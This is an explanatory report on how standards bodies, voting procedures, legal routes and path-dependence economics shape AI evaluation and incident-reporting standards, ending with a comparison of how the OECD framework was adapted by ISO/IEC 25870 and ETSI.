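# How existing standards bodies and practices shape AI evaluation and incident-reporting standards

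## What is a standard, and how does it come to bind an AI developer?

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Manufacturers follow standards for paper sizes, screw threads and electrical plugs, but following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Since 2017 an international committee has been writing standards for artificial intelligence. The organisations behind this work, their procedures and much of their vocabulary are far older than the systems they now deal with.

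Of the AI standards, those on evaluation and incident reporting bear most directly on safety. An AI evaluation is a planned test or measurement of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it can cause. An evaluation standard specifies how to run such a test so that a second tester can repeat it and compare results. ISO published one such standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). It gives requirements and guidance for applying an existing software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. The tester starts from the system's risks and picks techniques to match. For example, if a model that scores loan applications might wrongly reject people from one district more often than people from another, the tester would choose a technique that compares error rates between groups.

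An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, though some definitions also include events that could have led to harm. An incident-reporting standard defines the fields, or data elements, in a report of such an event, such as the date, the type of harm or the severity. The main international example is the draft standard ISO/IEC 25870, which NIST (the US measurement institute) describes as a "minimally sufficient set of data elements" for describing an AI incident. The draft grew out of the 29 reporting criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. If the loan model wrongly turned away several hundred people after going into service, the bank could use those fields to record the incident in a form that other organisations could count and compare. The draft doesn't cover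 how the bank should run its reporting system, and legislation sets the deadlines for telling an authority.

### The bodies and how they relate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national members. In ISO, each country has one member, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. The members cast the votes, so an engineer at an AI company has no vote at ISO. A member usually votes after a national committee of experts has agreed a position, and some members also consult the public. BSI, for example, invited comments on the incident-reporting project through its web page *ISO/IEC NP 25870* when the project was still a proposal.

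ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) traces SC 42 to a resolution at a 2017 plenary meeting in Vladivostok; the subcommittee first met in April 2018. According to ISO, ANSI holds the secretariat, the office that runs the subcommittee's business. Working groups draft the standards, and in 2024 their leaders came from countries including Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Outside organisations can join as liaisons. The OECD, the European Commission, the European telecommunications body ETSI and the benchmarking group MLCommons have the highest grade of liaison, category A, which lets them propose new projects and send experts but not vote.

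Europe has three recognised standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical technology) and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts join it through their national members, as the European Commission explains. So the same national member, and sometimes the same person, can work on both the European and the international text. Agreements between the European and international organisations formalise this overlap. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it whole.

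NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency and stands outside this system. It publishes guidance, including the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, and it prepares drafts for standards bodies to take up. One task group in its AI consortium writes "zero drafts" on testing and evaluation to submit for private-sector standardisation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The consortium began in 2023 with more than 280 organisations, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists building an "ecosystem" for evaluating AI systems among the consortium's current aims.

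NIST also houses a centre that tests AI models. It started as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's web page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name matches an executive order by President Trump renaming AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) described the order's effects inside the space agency in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The centre evaluates models for national-security risks and works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. Its listed tasks also include working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". National members at ISO may vote in their country's interest, but under ISO and IEC rules the person who leads a drafting project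 must put aside any national position.

### From proposal to publication

Those rules are the Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single set of procedures for both organisations. They take effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). Under the Directives, national members that take an active part in a given committee are its P-members, and those that observe are its O-members. A project passes through six stages, after an optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months.

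| Stage | Document | Who decides | Time under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting; at least four or five of them must also name experts | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The working group's experts, by consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | National members comment; the committee chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
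| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national members vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national members vote, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

Consensus in this system means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead even if they fail. The objector can appeal.

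The voting rules are stricter at the enquiry and approval stages. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The 70% in favour meets the two-thirds test, but if nobody else votes, the negatives make up 30% of the total and the draft fails. If ten other national members also vote, all in favour, the negatives fall to 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and the draft passes. Countries that took no active part in the committee can therefore secure approval for a draft that would fail on the active members' votes alone.

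At their default lengths, the ballots, comment period and publication step take 44 weeks in total. Committees also need time to draft the standard and to respond to every comment, as the rules require. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts the usual total at 18 to 36 months in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* and argues that such long procedures cannot keep pace with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The objection applies most strongly to standards that prescribe tests for a particular generation of models. A list of fields for an incident report should go out of date more slowly.

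The ISO/IEC 24970 project on AI system logging gives an idea of how long a standard takes to develop. It was registered on 15 March 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC AWI 24970*. It went out for enquiry twenty months later, on 20 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which lists it as both an international and a European draft. By September 2026 it had reached the final-draft stage, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. iTeh Standards lists June 2027 as the publication date of the European version, which would be 39 months after registration.

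The new Directives set a stricter time limit for such projects. ISO and IEC will automatically cancel any project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the approval stage within 36, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. According to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC AWI 25870*, the incident-reporting draft entered the work programme on 7 July 2025. It would therefore have until January 2028 to reach enquiry. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a newly registered project, with a draft from the working group.

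If a subject is still developing, or if members cannot agree on a full International Standard, a committee can take the quicker route of publishing a Technical Specification, which needs an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. The testing document described earlier is one, as the "TS" in its number shows. Two Technical Specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. That seems sensible for a field where people still disagree about how to test, though it lets developers choose between methods and makes results harder to compare.

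### How a voluntary text becomes an obligation

A published standard binds AI developers in practice only when something outside it gives it force. The four main routes are European product law, American state law, purchasing, and the courts.

In the European Union, the mechanism is the harmonised standard. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that sets out which legal requirements a standard should cover. They write the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law. If it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, along with an annex that maps each legal requirement to a clause of the standard. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the product breaks the law must prove that it does. Without that presumption, the provider would have to prove that the product complies.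 Providers may still choose another method and prove that it satisfies the law, but they bear the cost and uncertainty of doing so. Following the standard is therefore voluntary, but it may be the only option a company can afford, especially a small one.

This route currently covers only part of the industry. The Commission's request for standards under the EU AI Act covers ten areas for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. Among the areas are accuracy, robustness, logging and conformity assessment, in which the maker or a third party checks that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Incident reporting is not a separate area, though logging and the monitoring of products after sale come close. JTC 21 is writing new European standards where the international ones do not fit the Act. Developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code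 of practice instead, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity, which the Commission reserves for harmonised standards.

Two American state laws of 2025 use existing standards in another way. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most computation-heavy models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe in it how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Developers choose which standards to use, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to using a voluntary testing standard, the state can therefore enforce that commitment. This will probably lead careful lawyers to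 prefer vague wording in the frameworks.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives companies an incentive to follow a risk management framework. It forbids certain conduct, such as developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves. As enacted, it gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI version of NIST's risk management framework, or with another recognised framework for AI risk. NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance, but compliance with it could determine whether a company is liable in a Texas enforcement case.

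A buyer can make a standard binding through a contract, without any AI statute. A hospital, for example, can require a supplier to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, and a supplier that lets the certificate lapse is then in breach of contract. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so the certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well its product performs. Such a clause binds only the parties to the contract, but a buyer as large as a national government can influence a whole market. In the United States, NIST reports that its AI centre has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement for the government's USAi service. If agencies come to rely on those evaluations, developers that want federal customers will have a commercial reason to do well on the centre's tests,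 whatever the law requires.

In a negligence case, a US court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what a careful firm would have done. It can count against a developer that never adopted it. Following a standard helps the defence but does not guarantee success. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though fitting radios was not general practice in the trade, because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available precautions. By the same reasoning, a developer that ran every test in an outdated standard could still lose if a better test was available at modest cost.

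## Why do old standards steer new ones?

A developer can have good reasons to keep using an outdated test. Its staff know how to run the test, customers ask for the results by name, and new scores are only comparable with old ones if the method stays the same. These reasons would apply even if the test were poor. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices change the advantages and disadvantages of later ones. The idea comes from research on technologies such as keyboards and video recorders, and it applies fairly well, though not completely, to standards.

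### Increasing returns and lock-in

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to a machine that Christopher Sholes invented and that Remington took over in 1873. Its typebars jammed when keys were struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. By the mid-1890s other designs had largely removed the problem. One rival keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The makers of the rival machines still began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

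David explained this by three conditions. First, typists' skills had to match their typewriters, which he called technical interrelatedness. Second, each additional QWERTY machine made the skill more useful to typists, and each additional QWERTY typist made the machine more useful to employers, so the system became cheaper to use as it spread. Third, retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

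All three conditions can hold for a standard. A hospital incident database, for example, relies on staff who have learned to classify events in a certain way and on software that depends on certain fields, and it holds years of records. If ten hospitals already classify harm the same way, an eleventh gains by joining them because it can compare its figures with theirs. Reclassifying the old records would be slow, and impossible where nobody wrote down the information the new categories need. *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?* (David, 1994) makes a similar point about organisations in general, comparing their information channels and codes to long-lasting capital equipment.

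David used an urn of coloured balls to show why early events matter so much. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it along with another ball of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one white one, drawing red first raises the chance of red next time from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 150 of each, drawing red raises the chance by less than a fifth of a percentage point. In the stronger version that David applied to keyboards, the share of one colour eventually approaches 100%, but nobody can predict which colour it will be.

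*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the model, chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be efficient, and standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change the result. Expectations can make the problem worse, since people may choose a technology mainly because they think others will.

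Lock-in is a state in which no single organisation gains by leaving a standard, even if all would gain by leaving together. Suppose an old standard is worth 10 to each organisation and a better new one is worth 14, plus 0.1 in either case for every other organisation using the same standard. A hundred organisations use the old standard and none use the new one. A newcomer would get 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 from the old standard and only 14 from the new one, so it chooses the old one. This gives the next newcomer slightly more reason to do the same.

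If all 101 organisations used the new standard, each would get 14 + 10 = 24. But the existing users would first have to pay to switch, and whether they should move depends on how much that costs.

| What happens | Value to an existing user if switching costs 3 | Value if switching costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays with the old standard | 20 | 20 |
| One user moves alone | 11 | 9 |
| Everyone moves | 21 | 19 |

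If switching costs 3, existing users gain by moving together, but none would want to go first. If it costs 5, they lose by moving, so they are right to stay. In both cases, an outsider would see a hundred organisations using the worse of two standards.

A change doesn't always require persuading everyone. At a cost of 3, once 46 of the other hundred organisations have switched, each remaining user does better by switching too. A regulator or a large buyer could therefore start the change by moving about half the users. Unfortunately, this also works for bad changes. At a cost of 5, the remaining users start to follow once 56 have switched, and every organisation that switched ends up with 19 instead of 20.

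Counting future users can change whether a joint move is worthwhile overall. At a switching cost of 5, the move leaves each of the hundred existing users worse off by 1, but each newcomer gains 4 because newcomers have nothing to switch from. If more than 25 newcomers will join, the total gain exceeds the total loss. A committee of existing users would still have reason to vote against the move.

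### When is staying with an old standard a mistake?

The main critics of the lock-in theory are the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that history often affects which product or standard people use. Their complaint is that other economists go from this modest claim to the much stronger one that markets get stuck with avoidable mistakes. To keep the claims apart, they define three degrees of path dependence:

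- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but nobody loses by it. If two video formats had been equally good, it would not have mattered which one won.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third-degree:** the choice was worse, people knew or could have found out, and there was a feasible way to get the better result.

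Liebowitz and Margolis then argue that the third degree is rare. In an example from Arthur, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4. The first adopter picks A, and every later adopter has even more reason to pick it, although B would be worth more to everyone if more than thirty people adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters who knew these figures and expected plenty of others to join would pick B. Even if most adopters knew very little, someone better informed could buy the rights to B, subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. An avoidable loss would last only if somebody could see the better choice and still failed to profit from it.

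Their main case is the competition between the Betamax and VHS video recorder formats. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years after launching Betamax. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. A head start evidently did not protect Betamax from a rival that consumers preferred. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also ran laboratory market experiments in 2009 and found no cases in which participants stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

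Even the QWERTY keyboard may not have been a mistake. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to a newer layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days, but Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this history. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the claim that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also found that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Together, these two findings describe first-degree path dependence.

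It is less clear how much of this applies to standards committees. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative verdict to private markets and say that less is known about other settings. Ownership, their favourite remedy, works poorly for a test method. A publisher can sell copies of a standard, but most of the benefit of a better safety test goes to people who never buy one. Railway gauges are a closer comparison than video recorders. The economic history article *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is a technique rather than a product, and that it becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it.

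A committee, however, can arrange for its members to switch together, which thousands of separate typists could not do. This should make lock-in easier to escape than in a market, provided the members want to escape it. So a bad choice in standards work probably has more to do with who votes than with an inability to coordinate.

Third-degree path dependence is the right test of a poor choice. It occurs when people make a remediable error, meaning a worse choice that they could have avoided with what they knew at the time, and the gain from avoiding it would have outweighed the expense and effort. Under a looser test, almost every standard would count as a poor choice, because almost all contain something inherited and many look worse in hindsight. This test is still not easy for committees to pass. Liebowitz and Margolis count benefits to society as a whole, so future users and people harmed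 by AI systems count as well as the organisations that vote. They also include information that somebody could have obtained. If a two-week trial of a reporting form would have revealed a missing field, the committee can't defend the omission by saying that it never ran a trial.

### Imitation and professional habit

Besides weighing costs and benefits, organisations copy each other for reasons that have little to do with performance. The sociology paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field so alike. Coercive imitation results from pressure by governments or others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic imitation occurs when organisations that don't know what works copy one that appears successful. Normative imitation comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from job to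 job.

All three can act on one organisation at the same time. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, describes their effect on WNET, a New York public television station that DiMaggio and Powell observed. The Reagan administration had cut its funding, so the station was under pressure not to upset critics in Washington. It brought in consultants, who recommended the kind of top-down structure they were recommending to organisations across the country. The station had consisted of many small independent departments, but it came to look like any other broadcaster.

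DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that organisations imitate more when they are unsure how to reach their goals, and that a field becomes uniform faster when it has few visible models to choose from (both quoted in The Comparative Politics Blog Two's *The Iron Cage Revisited*). Both conditions apply to new AI standards. Nobody is sure which tests predict harm, and a committee looking for a complete, respected model of incident reporting will find only a handful. If the predictions hold, committees writing AI standards will copy more than committees revising a long-established standard, such as one for steel pipes.

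Trade law can coerce governments into following existing standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges member states to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. A government that wants its own AI test must therefore check whether an international one already exists. European law has a similar effect on developers through the presumption of conformity.

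### Why some countries have more influence

Path dependence and imitation help explain why committees reuse older material, but not whose material they choose. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010) argue in *Standards for global markets* that a country's influence at ISO and IEC depends on how well its own standards system fits the international one. In most European countries, a single national body covers nearly all subjects. That body is structured like ISO, so it quickly tells firms about proposed standards and combines their views into one national position. The United States has several hundred specialised standards bodies, which compete and earn much of their income by selling their own standards. They treat news about international projects as a benefit for paying members, and none can easily speak for them all.

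Early information matters at ISO and IEC because committees settle a standard's scope and main principles first and the details later. According to Büthe and Mattli, a committee can't reopen questions settled at an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright. Each project therefore has its own small-scale path dependence. An expert who supplies the first outline can influence everything that follows, but by the final vote there is little left to do except approve or reject the draft.

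To test the theory, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. Large majorities in both Europe and the United States expected standard-setting to become more international. But 93% of European firms thought standards should be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 52% of American firms. American firms also reported more often that the initial proposals for new international standards differed from their current practice. Firms in both regions said getting involved, and doing so early, was the most important reason for their successes.

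The survey fits neither of the two rival explanations that Büthe and Mattli consider. If national power decided the outcome, American and European firms should do about equally well, because the two sides have similar economic and political resources. If engineers simply searched for the best technical solution, a firm's nationality should make no difference. A comparison with finance also supports the theory. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli report that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards, where the American system is better coordinated. The advantage shifts between the two sides depending on whose domestic institutions are better coordinated.

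The survey is a limited guide to AI. It is more than twenty years old, it covered chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel, and it relied on firms' judgments of their own success. American institutions are now better placed at the start of AI standards projects than one would expect from the theory, since ANSI runs the secretariat of the international AI committee and NIST writes drafts for standards bodies to take up. Those drafts look like a sensible response to a system that favors those who take part early.

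### Signs of inheritance in a text

Some inheritance is easy to see in an ISO standard's clause for terms and definitions, where drafters who take a definition from another document normally add a note naming the source. Wording can also show where a text came from. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whereas safety standards usually define it by the probability and severity of harm. A company using the first definition may list lost revenue beside injured users, while a safety engineer using the second would start with the injuries. Drafters may borrow a definition because auditors and software already use it, which is an example of increasing returns, or out of professional habit, because they learned it in training.

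Normative references create a stronger link because they are part of a standard's requirements. If a new standard lists an older one as a normative reference, users need the older document to comply with the new one. A document in the bibliography is only background. A dated reference fixes one edition, while an undated one brings in each new edition as it appears, so the committee in charge of the older standard can change what the newer one requires, perhaps without discussing AI at all.

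A backward-compatibility rule requires a new format to accept material made for the old one. For example, every file in ASCII, an older American code for English text, is also valid in UTF-8, the most common text encoding on the web, so users could switch without converting their files. Such a rule makes switching easier, which might make it worthwhile in the earlier example. But it also prevents drafters from dropping or redefining old elements. They might have to keep a single box for "cause of failure" in an incident report, even though most AI incidents have several causes.

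Shared editors are harder to trace, because a published ISO standard names the responsible committee but not the people who wrote the text. Researchers have to look at meeting papers, drafts or the editors' own biographies. Finding that the same person edited both the old standard and the new one fits normative imitation, since people carry methods between organisations. It also fits Büthe and Mattli's account, since an experienced editor hears about a project early and knows how to prepare a draft. But the committee may have appointed that person only because they knew the most about the subject.

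Some pressures to imitate leave better evidence than others. Scott and Davis list rules, laws and sanctions as indicators of coercive pressure, and certification and accreditation as indicators of normative pressure, all of which researchers can look up. For mimetic pressure, they list common beliefs and shared ways of acting, which rarely appear in a standard. A committee that copied another because it was unsure what to do is unlikely to record that reason.

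### Telling path dependence from a sound decision

None of these signs shows that a committee chose badly. A committee may reuse a definition because it is the best available or because it never looked for another, and the wording will be the same either way. Boxenbaum also notes, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, that many studies treated similarity between organisations as the reason practices spread, when the original theory treated it as a possible result. To tell the explanations apart, it helps to look for evidence that only one of them predicts.

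Comparing committees that have the same task but start from different documents can help explain why they chose their text. If they write much the same text, its merits probably explain the choice, but if each reproduces its own predecessor, history is the better explanation. The OECD's incident framework led to two different standards, so it allows the reverse comparison, between groups that started from the same document. Such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the starting document, because the committees may also have different members or answer to different laws.

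Features that have outlived their purpose are another clue. QWERTY spread across the industry just as engineers were solving the jamming problem that had produced it. Suppose a form for reporting AI incidents requires a serial number, as a form for faulty machines would, even though the system is an online service that doesn't have one. A committee that had checked each field against its purpose would have removed this one or replaced it with a model version. Drafters who kept most of an old form but changed the parts that did not fit probably used some judgement.

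The best evidence comes from records made before the decision, such as a comparison of alternatives, trial results, or a ballot comment that proposed different wording and explained why. These records also help distinguish second-degree path dependence from a remediable error. A committee may have been unlucky if the first warning about a definition appeared three years after publication, but it had the information it needed if two national members objected during drafting and offered a workable replacement.

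Costs are still the hardest part to establish. A critic has to estimate what it would have cost to retrain staff, rewrite software and convert old records, then compare that with the harm a better standard would have prevented. In the earlier example, the difference between a switching cost of 3 and one of 5 reversed the answer for existing users, and real estimates are rarely that precise. The documents may not help much either. Büthe and Mattli relied on surveys and more than two hundred interviews partly because the international bodies they studied are required to keep only minimal records.

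## How did one OECD framework turn into two different standards?

The OECD published its framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, and two standards committees then used it as a starting point. ETSI published its version in March 2026. The joint ISO and IEC version, ISO/IEC 25870, is still a draft. The two versions share most of their fields, but an event that counts as an incident under one may not count under the other.

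### Where the 29 fields came from

The framework owes much to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and near harms from AI systems. Sean McGregor, who began work on the database in late 2018, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he took the idea from aviation and nuclear power, which systematically record their failures to avoid repeating them.

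Other collections followed, each with its own fields. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared McGregor's database with a similar one called AIAAIC. In May 2024 the databases held 657 and 905 incidents, but only six fields matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC also had fields for country and sector, and McGregor's had one for the people harmed. A researcher counting AI incidents in hospitals across both would have had to read the entries one by one.

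The OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. The group settled its definitions first, as Perset and Aranda (2024) describe in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. After reviewing more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws, the OECD decided to separate actual harm from potential harm. Under its definitions, an AI incident requires actual harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, whether to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

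This moved near misses out of the category where the AI Incident Database had put them, even though, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute, McGregor and Kevin Paeth both drew on their experience with the database when they advised the OECD on its definitions.

The OECD also defined more severe versions of both terms. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, and a serious hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda adapted the definition of a disaster from the United Nations and the Red Cross, and based the definition of an incident partly on the draft EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

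For the report itself, the OECD collected 88 possible fields from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in news reports. It kept ten fields because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, then chose another 19 to fill the gaps. The rule for the first ten was less strict than it sounds, because three of the sources were the OECD's own and a field could qualify without appearing in the AI Incident Database. At least one field also looks like a leftover from describing products rather than events. It covers the system's usage rights, with answers such as "fee-based" and "creative commons".

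Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the system are optional. That makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a customer may not know which model a company's chatbot uses. It also means that a collection of valid reports might not show which systems fail most often.

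### What each committee added

In spring 2025 the OECD itself presented the framework's 29 fields to SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, and asked for an international standard based on them. The proposal, which appears in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, warned that countries would otherwise develop different frameworks and find it much harder to align them later.

The project has since narrowed. Its proposed title was "Common reporting framework for AI incidents", but the draft covers only "data elements". The project editor is Michael Garris, who works at NIST, one of the organisations that co-chaired the OECD's expert group. His May 2026 presentation, *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, lists 36 elements in five categories, the largest of which describes the harm. The drafters framed the elements around the subcommittee's own standards on AI risk management, management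 systems and impact assessment. Their guiding principle is backward compatibility with the OECD framework. If they keep to it, all 29 original fields should remain in some form, with at least seven new ones.

The draft leaves out who must report an incident, to whom, and what makes an incident reportable, so a company could fill in all 36 elements correctly without knowing whether it had to send the report to anyone. Slides from a NIST (2026) workshop, by contrast, define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority within a set time. Leaving these questions out of the draft is probably the right choice for an international standard, because the answers depend on national law.

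The project was still at the working-draft stage in June 2026, and its target publication date is 19 October 2027. Under the Directives, the shortest comment period, the two ballots and the full time allowed for publication add up to 32 weeks. To meet the target, the committee draft would have to go out by early March 2027, or earlier to leave time for answering comments.

McGregor credits the OECD framework with starting both standards projects. This is clearly true of the ISO project, but ETSI's seems to have had its own origins in cybersecurity. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* described a plan for an "AI Common Incident Expression" with a scoring system, intended to meet needs in vulnerability reporting. ETSI's committee on securing AI kept the name, but the two parts it has published use the OECD's severity categories instead of a scoring system.

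The cybersecurity influence is clearest in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), which describes a directory rather than a report form. The committee modelled it on a system for tracking software flaws. The American non-profit MITRE has run the original system of this kind, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), since 1999 with US government funding. Approved organisations give each known flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a famous flaw in a logging library, so that supplier warnings, scanning tools and government notices can all use the same number for it. Global CVE, a newer system supported by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lets participating organisations assign numbers without going through one central body.

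ETSI's directory is similarly decentralised. Each entry has seven fields, five of them mandatory, that give a resource's type, name, address and contact. The resource can be a collection of incident reports, a technical specification or another directory. Anyone can host a copy, and nobody has to approve the entries. ETSI describes the Global CVE community as both "newly emerged" and "well-established" in the same sentence. That looks a lot like the imitation DiMaggio and Powell expected from organisations that are unsure what works.

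ETSI copied CVE's distributed structure but only partly copied its most useful feature, the unique identifier. Part 1 defines an identifier for each AI incident, but neither part includes a field for it in the incident report. The OECD's 29 fields don't include one either, perhaps because the OECD had in mind a single database that could number its own entries. With many databases, two may hold reports of the same event under different titles, and a researcher who combines them could count the event twice.

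### How the texts differ

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the report form. The form has 30 fields, the OECD's 29 plus a version number. The version number is mandatory, as are the seven fields that the OECD made mandatory.

| | OECD framework | ISO/IEC 25870 (draft of May 2026) | ETSI TS 104 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Common format for national and international monitoring | Data elements for any organisation that provides or uses AI | Report form, plus a directory of incident resources |
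| Fields in a report | 29, of which 7 mandatory | 36, as a "minimally sufficient" set | 30, of which 8 mandatory |
| Near miss | Hazard | Incident | Hazard |
| Security details | No separate fields | Left to other frameworks | Planned for Part 3 |
| Who must report, and to whom | Left to countries | Left open | Left open |

ETSI also changed some of the answers that a reporter can choose from:

| Field | OECD | ETSI | Result |
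|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Includes "disaster" | Lists "incident" twice and omits "disaster" | A disaster needs a free-text answer |
| Task of the AI system | Includes "content generation" | Omits it | A tool that makes fake videos has no obvious category |
| Type of harm | Public interest and critical infrastructure share one answer | Each has its own answer | ETSI's version is more precise |
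| Amount of harm | "Number of affected stakeholders" | "Quantification" | It is unclear what the reporter should count |

The form's severity list is almost certainly a mistake, because Part 1 defines a disaster and an annex to Part 2 reprints the OECD's table with both of the missing answers included.

The mistake matters more in the machine-readable version, which is a binding part of the standard. Its severity list repeats the mistake and leaves out the free-text option that the main text allows, so a form that followed it literally would have no way to record a disaster. This version is meant to be in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, but it lacks several commas, so ordinary software would reject it. It also has "tbd" where two web addresses should be.

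A change to the definition of a serious incident looks more deliberate. ETSI took most of its definitions from the OECD but used the EU AI Act's wording for this one. Under the OECD's definition, a violation of rights has to be serious, and it is judged by whatever law applies locally. ETSI's definition covers any infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, but not violations of other countries' laws. If a Brazilian agency's AI system wrongly cut off benefits to thousands of people, this could be a serious incident under the OECD's definition, but under ETSI's it would probably be an ordinary incident unless it seriously harmed someone's health. This is odd for a document with "Global Framework" in its title, though the wording would be convenient for a European company that already has to apply the Act.

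### One near miss under both standards

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft prescriptions. The system suggests ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner, a pharmacist notices, and the patient receives the right amount.

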